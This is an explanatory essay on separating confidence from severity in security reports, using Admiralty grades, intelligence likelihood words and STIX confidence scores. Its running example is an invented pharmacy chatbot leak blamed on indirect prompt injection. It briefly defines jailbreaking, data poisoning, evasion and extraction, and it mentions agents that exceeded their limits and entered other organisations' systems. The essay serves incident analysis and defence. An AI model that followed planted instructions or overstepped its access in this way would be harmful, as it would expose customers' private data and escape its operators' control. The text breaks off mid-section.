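# Confidence and severity in reports of AI security threats and incidents

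## The two questions a security report answers

A security report is a notice that a computer system has a weakness, that someone has attacked it, or that an attack has done harm. It may come from a company, a government agency or a lone researcher, and its readers are the people who may have to act on it. Reports range from many pages of prose to short records that one program sends to another.

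A security report of any kind contains two judgments. Confidence is how sure the author is that the claim is correct. Severity is how much harm a weakness could cause, or an incident has caused, if the report is true. People constantly confuse the two, often because a reporting form has room for only one number. The judgments are harder to separate for attacks on AI systems, because the evidence may be a single report or demonstration.

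### One screenshot

In an invented case, an online pharmacy runs a customer-service assistant built on a large language model. The assistant searches a store of help documents before it answers, and it can look up orders in the customer database. A customer who had asked about a late parcel sends in a screenshot of the reply, which lists the names, email addresses and recent orders of four other people. The reply cites a document whose title nobody on the support team recognises. The support manager guesses that someone planted a document containing instructions in the store, and that the assistant followed them. The screenshot is the only evidence, because nobody has opened the document store, read the logs or phoned the four customers.

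One question is whether the reported event happened. Anyone can edit a screenshot of a model revealing private records, and even a genuine screenshot may show false records, because language models can make up convincing details. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a model that reveals personal information may attach it to the wrong person. Researchers who extract such data on purpose also face this problem. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that recovered over 10,000 pieces of training data from ChatGPT for $200 in query costs, and then needed a further test to tell memorised output from invented output.

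The records could also be real even if nobody planted a document, perhaps because the lookup tool has a bug. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a method for investigating AI systems after an incident, and its list of possible causes includes a model that worked as intended and produced a harmful output without an attack. So the manager's story contains at least three claims: the picture is genuine, the records are real, and a planted document caused the leak. Someone could reasonably be nearly certain of the leak and still have no idea whether there was an attacker.

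To judge how bad the incident is, the manager has to put the doubts aside and take the picture as true. On that assumption, four people's pharmacy orders have gone to a stranger, and the same trick might work again.

Suppose an engineer then finds the exact reply in the server log. Confidence rises a great deal, but severity stays the same because the leak still affects the same four people and the same data. If the log instead shows an ordinary answer about a parcel, confidence falls sharply, though a leak of four people's orders would still be as bad as it first seemed.

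Severity can also change while confidence stays the same. The screenshot lists the orders by product code, and when someone first looks up the codes, the products turn out to be HIV medicines, not shampoo. That is far worse for the four customers, but it gives no new reason to think the screenshot is genuine, because a forger could have copied either kind of code as easily.

Some discoveries change both judgments. If the engineer finds that the lookup tool will fetch any customer's orders without checking who is asking, the leak becomes easier to believe, and the possible harm grows from four people to the whole customer base. These are still two changes to record, and one may be much larger than the other.

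### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw or weakness that an attacker can exploit. Such a flaw often gets a public identifier under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) scheme, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of reports of attacks on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a US government guide to scoring these flaws, a CVE record should exist only if the flaw affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. These terms refer roughly to who can read the data, who can change it, and whether the system stays usable.

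People sometimes disagree about whether something is a security flaw. Colter and colleagues give the example of Ray, software that runs AI workloads across many machines. One of its interfaces accepted jobs without checking authorisation, but security scans did not check for this because people disputed whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Unknown attackers used the interface for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency.

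A threat is something that could exploit a weakness or do harm in another way. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), another NIST publication, defines it as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, for example by unauthorised access or disclosure. The people behind a threat are called threat actors. A threat and a vulnerability could each exist for years without the other. At the pharmacy, the vulnerability would be that the assistant treats text in a stored document as an instruction, and the threat would be a person who wants customer records and can get a document into the document store.

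*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, distinguishes events, adverse events and cybersecurity incidents. An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing equipment, such as a login. An adverse event is one with a bad consequence, whatever the cause, so a flood in the server room counts. A cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system. A breach of law or security policy, or the imminent threat of one, is also an incident. Nelson and colleagues add that it often takes more analysis to decide whether adverse events mean that an incident has occurred. This is the "did this happen?" question, which the pharmacy cannot yet answer.

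According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident more narrowly, as an event in which harm occurred. Suppose the planted document is in the store but no customer has triggered it yet. The pharmacy probably already has an incident under NIST's definition, because the danger is imminent, but it has at most a near miss under the OECD's. Two authors could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there is an incident.

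Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. They mention recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and got into other organisations' systems. AI systems caused those incidents, whereas at the pharmacy an AI system was perhaps the victim.

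An indicator is a technical trace which suggests that an attack is coming or under way, or that a compromise may already have happened. It is uncertain by definition. Johnson and colleagues give examples such as a suspicious web address or the hash of a malicious file (a short code computed from the file's contents and used to recognise it). Threat intelligence is such information after someone has gathered and interpreted it so that others can base decisions on it. The hash of the planted document would be an indicator, while an account of who plants such documents and what they do with the records would be intelligence.

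Severity also differs from risk. The National Vulnerability Database describes the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, as a measure of severity that "is not a measure of risk". Risk depends on likelihood as well as harm, and it is specific to an organisation. Two pharmacies, for example, might have the same AI assistant, the same flaw and the same customer data. One lets dozens of suppliers upload documents to its document store, while at the other two employees write every document. The severity is the same for both, but an attacker is much more likely to succeed at the first pharmacy, so its risk is higher.

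Uncertainty can still affect a severity score. Vendors sometimes announce a vulnerability without publishing the details. The National Vulnerability Database's policy, last updated in June 2024, is to assume the worst in such cases and give the vulnerability 10.0, the highest possible score. This is defensible for defenders who would rather overestimate a threat than underestimate it. But a reader who sees only the 10.0 cannot tell whether the flaw is known to be severe or got that score because its details were unpublished.

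### Who writes reports, who reads them, and why machines need fixed fields

Johnson and colleagues list the usual sources of security alerts: government response teams, industry groups that pool what their members see, software vendors' security teams, commercial security firms and independent researchers. The readers also vary. A system administrator wants to know what to block, while a privacy officer wants to know whether the pharmacy must write to four customers and what it can truthfully tell them.

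Attacks on AI have their own reporting channels. In September 2024 MITRE, the American non-profit that runs CVE, launched an AI Incident Sharing initiative, through which trusted contributors share anonymised reports of real incidents with each other. Colter and colleagues compare it to the aviation industry's arrangements for sharing incident reports. They built its records on STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence.

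A standard format is useful because programs read many of these reports. Johnson and colleagues explain that common formats let organisations and their tools exchange information at machine speed, and that tools can search and analyse structured data much more readily than free text or images like the pharmacy's evidence. A program can compare a number with a threshold, and then block an address or move a case to the top of a queue. A simple filter like this will not pick up the doubt in a sentence such as "we have only the customer's word for this", so the report needs a separate field to convey that doubt to the program.

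If a record has a single field for how serious the case is, an author who is unsure can either enter the full severity, which hides the doubt, or lower the score to allow for the doubt, which hides the possible harm. Once authors start lowering scores, a middling score might mean a minor leak with solid proof or a possible disaster with almost none. The leak can wait for the next round of repairs, but someone needs to investigate the possible disaster today.

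Johnson and colleagues advise people to confirm that a report is correct and that the threat is relevant to them before acting on it, and to understand the risks of both using the information and ignoring it. A single score that merges confidence and severity is little help with these checks.

Fixed fields also have drawbacks. Pustozerova and colleagues favour categories over narrative text, mainly for privacy, since a free description can reveal who the victim was. They accept that coarse categories blur differences that matter, while very fine ones can still identify the victim because so few cases share the same combination. Fixed fields are also poorly suited to recording conflicting accounts, and they caution that there may be no single agreed account of what happened where people and agents interact.

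### The main attacks on AI systems

Attack names are less settled than the names above, and Vassilev and colleagues' definitions are a good place to start.

- Prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to the instructions its designer wrote. In the direct form the user types the hostile text, and in the indirect form the attacker puts it in something the model will read, such as a stored document.
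- Jailbreaking is wording a request so as to get past the restrictions on what a model will produce. Asking the model to play a character who has no rules is a well-known way to do it.
- In data poisoning the attacker controls part of the data on which developers train a model. A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular word appears in a request.
- Evasion leaves the model alone and alters the input, so that the model misclassifies it. Altered images have led vision systems to take stop signs for speed-limit signs.
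- Model extraction is the use of carefully chosen queries to learn a model's architecture or its parameters, the numbers that training has set.

By these definitions the pharmacy's planted document is an indirect prompt injection, and nobody has touched the training data. Many people would still say that someone had "poisoned" the store, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list "RAG poisoning" as a separate cause. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question.) The distinction affects the repair, because deleting the document may be enough to stop a prompt injection, whereas a model that has learned from poisoned data keeps the bad behaviour until its developers retrain or replace it.

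Evidence of such attacks is often thin, partly because attackers have had easier options. Pustozerova and colleagues find an extensive academic literature on attacks against AI but relatively few documented incidents in operation, since phishing and stolen passwords are cheaper and more reliable. The way the systems work also limits the evidence. The full text that a model received, including retrieved documents, is usually gone once the request is over unless someone logged it, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain. The document store changes as staff add and remove files, and the company that supplies the model may update it without telling anyone. Even if nothing has changed, the same question may produce a different answer. Usually only the supplier has access to the evidence that would best explain the behaviour, such as the model's parameters and training data. *Incident Analysis for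 AI Agents* (2025) recommends that reports give the exact model and system version and that developers keep a change log for every new version. Without such records, an engineer at the pharmacy who re-enters the customer's question and gets a harmless answer about a parcel learns very little.

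## What analysts mean by confidence

If the pharmacy's support manager writes "low confidence" at the top of the report about the leaked orders, an engineer who reads it cannot tell what the manager means. The manager might mean that the customer's reliability is unknown, that the story sounds far-fetched, that an attack is improbable, or that the whole explanation is a guess. The engineer would respond differently in each case.

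Intelligence agencies have struggled with this problem since at least the 1950s, and it helps to give each judgment its own name.

- Source reliability is how far a source has earned trust in the past, whatever the source says now. Has this customer sent in accurate complaints before?
- Information credibility is how plausible and how well corroborated one particular piece of information is. Does the screenshot fit what the pharmacy knows about its assistant, and does anything else support it?
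- Likelihood is the probability that something happened or will happen. What are the chances that someone planted a document?
- Analytic confidence is how well founded a judgment is, given the evidence behind it. If the manager puts the chance of a planted document at 60%, what does the 60% rest on?

### Grading a source and its information

Military intelligence officers use a system usually called the Admiralty code to grade source reliability with a letter and information credibility with a digit. The definitions below paraphrase *FM 2-22.3* (2006), a US Army manual on collecting intelligence from people.

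| Source | Label | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | No doubt about the source, and a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt, and valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt, but valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt, but valid information in the past |
| E | Unreliable | A history of invalid information |
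| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for a grade |

| Information | Label | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Other independent sources confirm it, and it is logical and fits other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed, reasonably logical, and agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed, possible but not logical, with no other information on the subject |
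| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed and not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for a grade |

The letter depends entirely on what the source has reported before. A source with no history must get an F, and officers generally give a 6 to completely new information that they have no way to check. F and 6 therefore mean "unknown", not "untrustworthy" or "false", although they come at the end of each scale, where the worst grade would normally be. Anyone who ranks reports from A to F will put an honest first-time source below one that is known to lie.

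The pharmacy's customer has never reported anything before, so they get an F. The digit is harder to choose. Language models sometimes reveal private data, so a 3 seems fair, but someone who has never heard of such a leak might choose a 4 or a 6. This will often happen with new kinds of attack, because the digit depends on how a report fits with what the rater already knows.

The two grades can differ widely. Suppose a security researcher who has always been right forwards a rumour from a chat room that someone is selling the pharmacy's records. The researcher is graded A, but the rumour might be graded 3 or 6. The A adds little here, because the researcher knows no more about the sale than anyone else in the chat room. A rater who treats the anonymous poster as the source would write F instead, so the record should make clear who the source is. Conversely, a known liar might tell the pharmacy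 that its server log contains the leaked reply. If an engineer finds it there, the liar is still graded E, but the information is now graded 1.

Confirmation can also mislead. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asks what a rater should do when a few sources confirm each other by repeating the same highly improbable story. The word "independent" in the definition of a 1 rating helps if raters take it seriously and count three blogs that copy one screenshot as one source.

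### How officers used the code

Samet tested how 37 US Army captains understood the code. They were near the end of a military intelligence course, and 21 had used the ratings before. They did most of the written exercises twice, two weeks apart.

In one exercise, the officers knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps and had to pick the more likely target. One report, rated A3 for example, named the first camp, and another, rated C1 for example, named the second. In about three-quarters of their choices, the officers followed the report with the better digit, even though its source had the worse letter.

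In another exercise, the officers estimated how likely a report was to be true, given both its ratings. On average, they gave about 75% to a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) and 38% to an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5). A two-letter drop in the source's rating lowered their estimates about as much as a one-digit drop in the report's rating.

The officers largely agreed on which combinations were better but disagreed on what probabilities the ratings stood for. "Possibly true" meant 40% to one officer and 80% to another. Estimates for a "not usually reliable" source ranged from about 15% to 70%. Each officer was fairly consistent from one session to the next, so the variation mostly reflected lasting differences between officers.

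The Army's manual at the time told raters to judge the source and the information independently. Samet tested whether officers did so by giving them one rating and asking them to estimate the chances of each value for the other. Ten of the 37 officers treated the ratings as unrelated. The other 27 expected them to match, so they thought a source rated C was likely to provide information rated 3. Samet also summarises an earlier study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from an Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had both ratings. Of those that did, 87% had matching ratings, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were rated B2.

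Some matching between the letter and the digit is reasonable, because reliable sources tend to send true reports. But when three-quarters of the ratings are B2, people seem to be writing B2 out of habit, and then neither the letter nor the digit is very informative.

Samet's study was small, and its participants were students doing a paper exercise. Samet also excluded 12 officers whose answers were incoherent, so the results may overstate how well officers understood the code. Still, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

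Samet suggested replacing both ratings with one number for the likelihood that a report is true, taking the source's past record into account. Of the 37 officers, 21 also wanted a single scale. It would be simpler, and raters would no longer have to pretend that they keep the two judgments apart. But it would hide the reason for the doubt, which determines what to check next. The pharmacy should find out who the customer is if it doubts the customer, and open the server log if it doubts the screenshot.

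### Words for likelihood

In March 1951, a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, later met the head of the State Department's planning staff, who asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This alarmed the planner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

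Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings of such words. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but soon saw that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They also doubted that a reader could recover exact odds from a phrase. Their second chart had five grades:

- "almost certain", about 93%, give or take 6 points;
- "probable", about 75%, give or take 12;
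- "chances about even", about 50%, give or take 10;
- "probably not", about 30%, give or take 10;
- "almost certainly not", about 7%, give or take 5.

Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted writers to use it without an adjective. "Serious possibility" broke this rule. He thought the Admiralty code broke it too, because it makes "possibly true" the middle grade on a scale of odds. He also pointed out a problem with combining hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" should mean about 56%, which is almost certainly not what the writer intended.

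Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he disparagingly called the "poets", thought the project was nonsense. One objected that artificial definitions give language a bogus precision. Kent was more troubled by the point that many readers are poets too, and will take a general impression from a carefully chosen word regardless of the chart. He accepted this and said he deplored it. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

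Kent never got his chart printed in every estimate, but US intelligence agencies now have an official one in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets their standards for analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which issues the directive, first set the standards in 2007. It revised and approved them in 2015 and again in 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts who express likelihood to use one of two sets of words.

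| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets, and a report that mixes them must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. But ODNI defines its words differently from Kent. An event with an 85% chance is "probable" on Kent's chart and "highly probable" on ODNI's. A pharmacy that borrows these words should say whose definitions it is using, and preferably print them in the report.

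### How well founded is the estimate?

ICD 203 asks analysts to explain how likely the event in a major judgment is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Their confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well they understand the topic. ODNI also wants them to describe a source's access to the information and any motive or bias, which would help readers assess a rumour forwarded by a researcher.

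Under ODNI's rule, analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood, because people often use "confident" to mean "likely". Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a commentary on a US intelligence estimate, gives the example of someone who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl. This is harmless in conversation but ambiguous in a report. "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" might mean that the chance of an attack is moderate, or that it is high and the author has moderately good reasons for believing so. Following the rule, the pharmacy would write something like this: "It is unlikely that anyone planted a document. We have high confidence in this judgment because an engineer has read every document in the store."

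ODNI defines the likelihood words with percentages but sets no such thresholds for high or low confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, find the guidelines of two US intelligence bodies similarly vague. Under those guidelines, analysts should consider factors such as the amount of information, gaps in knowledge, possible deception and the strength of the reasoning. These seem hard to combine on one scale. Even the number of sources is an imperfect guide, since one decisive source may be enough.

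A report needs to state likelihood and analytic confidence separately because the same estimate can have very different support. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a political analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because a rigorous study shows an even race, or because the analyst has not studied the race at all.

Two estimates of 50% can differ in how much further investigation could change them. Suppose the pharmacy's AI supplier sent a random half of all conversations to a faulty version of the model and kept no record of which ones. The customer's conversation had a 50% chance of going to the faulty version. That estimate is very well founded, and there may be no further evidence to check. Now suppose the manager says there is a 50% chance that someone planted a document, but has checked nothing. An hour with the logs and the document store could move that estimate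 close to 0% or 100%, so the manager should spend the hour.

Friedman and Zeckhauser divide analytic confidence into three parts.

- Reliability of available evidence is how far a judgment rests on facts about the case and not on what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- Range of reasonable opinion is how far sensible people could differ after seeing the same evidence. Three engineers might all put the chance of an attack between 40% and 60%, or anywhere from 10% to 90%.
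- Responsiveness to new information is how much the estimate might move if someone investigated further.

They use "second-order uncertainty", the weight an analyst gives to each possible probability from 0% to 100%, to show that these can be measured in principle. For the faulty model version, all the weight is on 50%. For the manager's guess, it might be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which also averages 50%. The spread corresponds to the range of reasonable opinion. To measure the reliability of the evidence, an analyst would ask how much the weights would change if every possibility had started with equal weight. If they would change a lot, the judgment still depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. Responsiveness is how far the weights might shift after more study.

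These parts can also vary independently. The manager's evidence is equally poor today whether the pharmacy has deleted its logs or nobody has read them yet. It will probably stay poor if the logs are gone, but it might be excellent by tomorrow if they still exist. A reader who sees only "low confidence" can't tell whether it is worth waiting.

Analysts can also assign a very high likelihood when the evidence is weak. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 about al-Kibar, a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden was virtually certain that al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts could not find the other parts of such a programme, so he gave the judgment low confidence. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike.

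An analyst can call something "almost certain, with low confidence" without contradiction if the near-certainty comes from general beliefs about the world and not from evidence about the case. For example, a doctor may tell a patient that a rare disease is very unlikely simply because hardly anyone has it. After a long series of tests, the doctor could say the same thing with much better grounds.

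In classical decision theory, a probability contains essentially everything a decision needs. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that, on this view, a person choosing between actions should treat two estimates of 50% alike. They reply that many people think it wrong to harm someone without concrete evidence, however likely the person's guilt seems. Before the pharmacy cuts off a supplier for planting a document, it should have more than a hunch that suppliers are usually to blame. The classical argument also allows for investigating first, and whether to do so is often what the writer of an incident report most needs to decide.

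People seem able to use these distinctions. In an experiment with officials recruited through the US National War College, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that each of the three parts separately affected how the officials evaluated high-stakes decisions. In a second experiment, inexperienced people recruited online could consistently tell the parts apart when making political forecasts. But both surveys were designed around the distinctions, and a support manager filling in a box marked "confidence" without instructions may well do worse.

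### Words or numbers

Since people disagree so much about what words mean, it is natural to ask analysts for percentages. In the 1970s the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency asked why his analysts could not use percentages as weather forecasters did, according to Marchio's history, *If the Weatherman Can*. The main argument for percentages is that nobody can read 70% as 20%. Wheaton (2008), in *What Do Words Of Estimative Probability Mean?*, describes the opposing argument that intelligence analysis is imprecise by nature and that decision-makers might misunderstand a number.

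Numerical estimates raise a worry about false precision, because a manager who writes "63%" after a glance at one screenshot seems to have calculated something. In *How Quantifying Probability Assessments Influences Analysis and Decision Making*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser describe a stronger version of this worry, that numbers push analysts and decision-makers towards overconfident action. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), they observe that people have often used such claims to justify vague language, but few had tested them rigorously.

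*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) compares probabilities expressed in words and in numbers, using 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges. For each of 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, each official estimated the chance that it was true. Most answers were percentages, but a random subset used phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain".

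The officials were badly overconfident, meaning their estimates of likelihood were too extreme. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Using words instead of numbers made no meaningful difference, so vague words did not make the officials' beliefs more cautious. The result does not show how readers react to a number in someone else's report, which is the other half of the worry about false precision.

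The officials were giving quick answers to a survey, whereas careful analysis can be underconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found systematic underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit. A support manager's first note about a screenshot is probably more like a survey answer, so it is more likely to be overconfident.

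Numbers also make such errors easier to find. If the pharmacy records percentages, it can later check whether about 70% of the cases it put at 70% turned out to be true. The defence colleges gave officials this kind of feedback, and two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

A writer can use both words and numbers. When Samet asked the 37 officers what a single new scale should use, 18 wanted both, 11 wanted only numbers and 8 wanted only words. Writing "likely (55–80%)" shows readers what the word means without claiming that the author can distinguish 63% from 64%. The range defines "likely" and is not a margin of error. A wild guess and a careful study can both lead to "likely (55–80%)", so the report still needs a sentence about the evidence.

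An estimate can easily get separated from the warning about how to use it. Kent's office once had to produce tables of how another country might divide a stockpile of nuclear material among weapons, when neither the material nor the weapons existed yet. The staff wrote the proper warnings but worried that someone would separate the tables from them, so they printed a notice in red across the tables telling readers not to use the figures without the full warning. A program that converts a rating such as "B2" or "likely" into a number from 0 to 100 can lose the warning in the same way.

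## How threat-intelligence formats record confidence

If the pharmacy wants to warn other companies about the leak, it will probably have to turn its manager's doubts into a number that a program can read. STIX, a standard published by the standards organisation OASIS, has a field for this number. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), OASIS's draft of corrections to the standard, gives the rules for the field.

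OASIS (2025) took public comments on the draft until May 2025, and none of the listed corrections changes the rules on confidence. STIX 2.1 still seems to be the latest version, since OASIS named it as the published standard on its committee page in April 2026.

### The confidence field

A STIX record is a set of objects joined by links. Domain objects describe things analysts reason about, such as an incident, a threat actor or a piece of malware. Cyber-observable objects hold raw technical facts, such as a file or a network address. Relationship objects link other objects, such as a piece of malware and the group that uses it.

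An author can attach a confidence score, a whole number from 0 to 100, to a STIX domain object or relationship. OASIS defines the score as the confidence "that the creator has in the correctness of their data". If the author leaves the score out, the confidence is unspecified, so programs should not read a missing score as 0. OASIS's *STIX Best Practices Guide Version 1.0.0* (2022) recommends a score on every object to help readers judge how useful the object is.

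Cyber-observable objects can't have a confidence score. OASIS treats them as facts about what happened on a network or computer. This is reasonable for an address in a firewall log, but the customer's screenshot could be forged. The manager can store the screenshot in a cyber-observable object, but has to put any doubt about it in an Observed Data object, a domain object that records that someone saw something.

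### Several claims, one number

A STIX object often contains several claims. OASIS gives the example of a Threat Actor object that describes an invented gang, Evil Org, as a crime syndicate with advanced skills and the goals of stealing bank money and credit cards. If the object's creator adds a confidence score of 70, a reader can't tell whether the doubt is about the gang's existence, its skills or its goals.

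The 70 might also be the chance that the whole description is right, which could be much lower than the chance that any one detail is right. A creator who is 90% sure of each of five independent details should be only about 59% sure that all five are correct. OASIS doesn't specify which of these the score should mean.

Authors can avoid some of this by putting doubtful claims in relationship objects. STIX also allows a simpler link, stored as a field inside an object, but OASIS intends it for links that are inherent to the object and don't need a confidence score.

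The pharmacy could publish an Incident object for the leak, an Attack Pattern object for indirect prompt injection, and a relationship recording the claim that the injection caused the leak. The manager might give the incident a confidence of 60 and the relationship a 30. If an engineer then finds the reply in the server log, the manager might raise the incident to 95 but leave the relationship at 30, because the log confirms the leak but not its cause. These numbers don't measure the harm, which authors can record in an optional extension.

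The relationship also needs a specific name, such as "caused-by", and STIX allows custom names. STIX's built-in "related-to" relationship is so vague that a confidence score for it would mean very little.

### Converting other scales

Many analysts express confidence in words or on a shorter scale, so OASIS provides conversion tables for five common scales. A tool that displays STIX confidence on one of these scales must use the official conversion. The table below combines four of the conversion tables. When a tool receives a number, it displays the label from the row that includes that number. When an author picks a label, the tool records the number shown in brackets.

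| STIX number | Low to high | Admiralty digit | Estimative words | ICD 203 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (0) | 5 Improbable (10) | Impossible (0) | Almost no chance (5) |
| 1–9 | Low (15) | 5 Improbable (10) | Highly unlikely (10) | Almost no chance (5) |
| 10–19 | Low (15) | 5 Improbable (10) | Highly unlikely (10) | Very unlikely (15) |
| 20–29 | Low (15) | 4 Doubtful (30) | Unlikely (30) | Unlikely (30) |
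| 30–39 | Medium (50) | 4 Doubtful (30) | Unlikely (30) | Unlikely (30) |
| 40–59 | Medium (50) | 3 Possibly true (50) | Even chance (50) | Roughly even chance (50) |
| 60–69 | Medium (50) | 2 Probably true (70) | Likely (70) | Likely (70) |
| 70–79 | High (85) | 2 Probably true (70) | Likely (70) | Likely (70) |
| 80–89 | High (85) | 1 Confirmed (90) | Highly likely (90) | Very likely (85) |
| 90–99 | High (85) | 1 Confirmed (90) | Highly likely (90) | Almost certain (95) |
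| 100 | High (85) | 1 Confirmed (90) | Certain (100) | Almost certain (95) |

The fifth scale runs from 0 to 10. A tool multiplies the author's choice by ten and rounds to the nearest ten when it converts back. An Admiralty 6, which means the information can't be judged, has no numeric equivalent, so the tool leaves the confidence field out. Omitting the field is better than writing 0, but a reader can't tell whether the author considered the question and couldn't answer it or never filled in the field.

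The Admiralty digit grades the credibility of information, while the estimative words and the ICD 203 words express likelihood. "Low", "medium" and "high" could refer to credibility, likelihood or analytic confidence. The middle grade on each of these scales is converted to 50.

Converting confidence ratings between scales can badly distort what an author meant. Suppose the manager gives the planted-document theory "low" confidence, meaning only that nobody has checked it yet. The tool records this as 15, and another company's tool displays 15 as "very unlikely". A third tool displays it as an Admiralty 5, which is supposed to mean that other information contradicts the report.

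OASIS's definition suggests that the number should be the chance that the claim is correct. If so, a well-founded 50 looks the same as a guessed 50, and an analyst who follows ICD 203 has no separate field for analytic confidence.

The ICD 203 column also differs slightly from ODNI's own percentages. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 92% would call it "very likely" under ODNI's rules, but a STIX tool that receives 92 displays "almost certain". The difference probably comes from a chart in Bret Jordan's *Confidence Mappings* (2017). Jordan, one of the editors of STIX 2.1, wrote that he had taken "minor artistic license" with the boundaries to make the scales line up better.

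### From 69 to 50, and from 70 to 85

A confidence score can also change when a platform converts it to a label and back. EclecticIQ's threat-intelligence platform stores confidence as "none", "low", "medium" or "high". According to EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, the platform converts scores of 30–69 to "medium" and scores of 70–100 to "high". On export, "medium" becomes 50 and "high" becomes 85.

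A score of 69 therefore becomes 50, and a score of 70 becomes 85, so a one-point difference grows to 35 points without any new evidence. Scores of 30 and 69 both become 50, which removes the difference between them. A company that automatically blocks anything with a score of 80 or more would not act on the original 70, but would act on the same claim after the platform converted its score to 85.

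The table below shows the effect in words. It follows an Admiralty digit from a sender, through a platform that converts it the way EclecticIQ's does, to a recipient who also uses the Admiralty code.

| Sender's grade | Number sent | Platform's label | Number exported | Recipient's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Confirmed | 90 | High | 85 | 1 Confirmed |
| 2 Probably true | 70 | High | 85 | 1 Confirmed |
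| 3 Possibly true | 50 | Medium | 50 | 3 Possibly true |
| 4 Doubtful | 30 | Medium | 50 | 3 Possibly true |
| 5 Improbable | 10 | Low | 15 | 5 Improbable |

The second row is the worst, because the sender thought the information was probably true but had no confirmation, while the recipient's screen shows it as confirmed by other sources.

EclecticIQ's conversion complies with OASIS's tables, as the company notes. Showing only a few labels also has a good case behind it, since hardly anyone can tell a 69 from a 70 on the evidence. But exporting the middle of the range in place of the original number does damage. The platform keeps the original in a separate field but doesn't use it or put it in the exported object's confidence field. Exporting the original number would be safer unless a user has deliberately changed the rating.

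### The argument over the Admiralty code

Members of the OASIS committee foresaw some of these problems in September 2016, when they discussed on their mailing list whether to adopt a wide numerical scale. They drew on a proposal from MISP, a threat-sharing platform whose users label information with terms from shared vocabularies called taxonomies. Alexandre Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, explained that the proposal had a scale of 1 to 5 for human analysts and a wider range mainly for machines. He saw its clear written descriptions as an improvement on the "high", "medium" and "low" that STIX used at the time.

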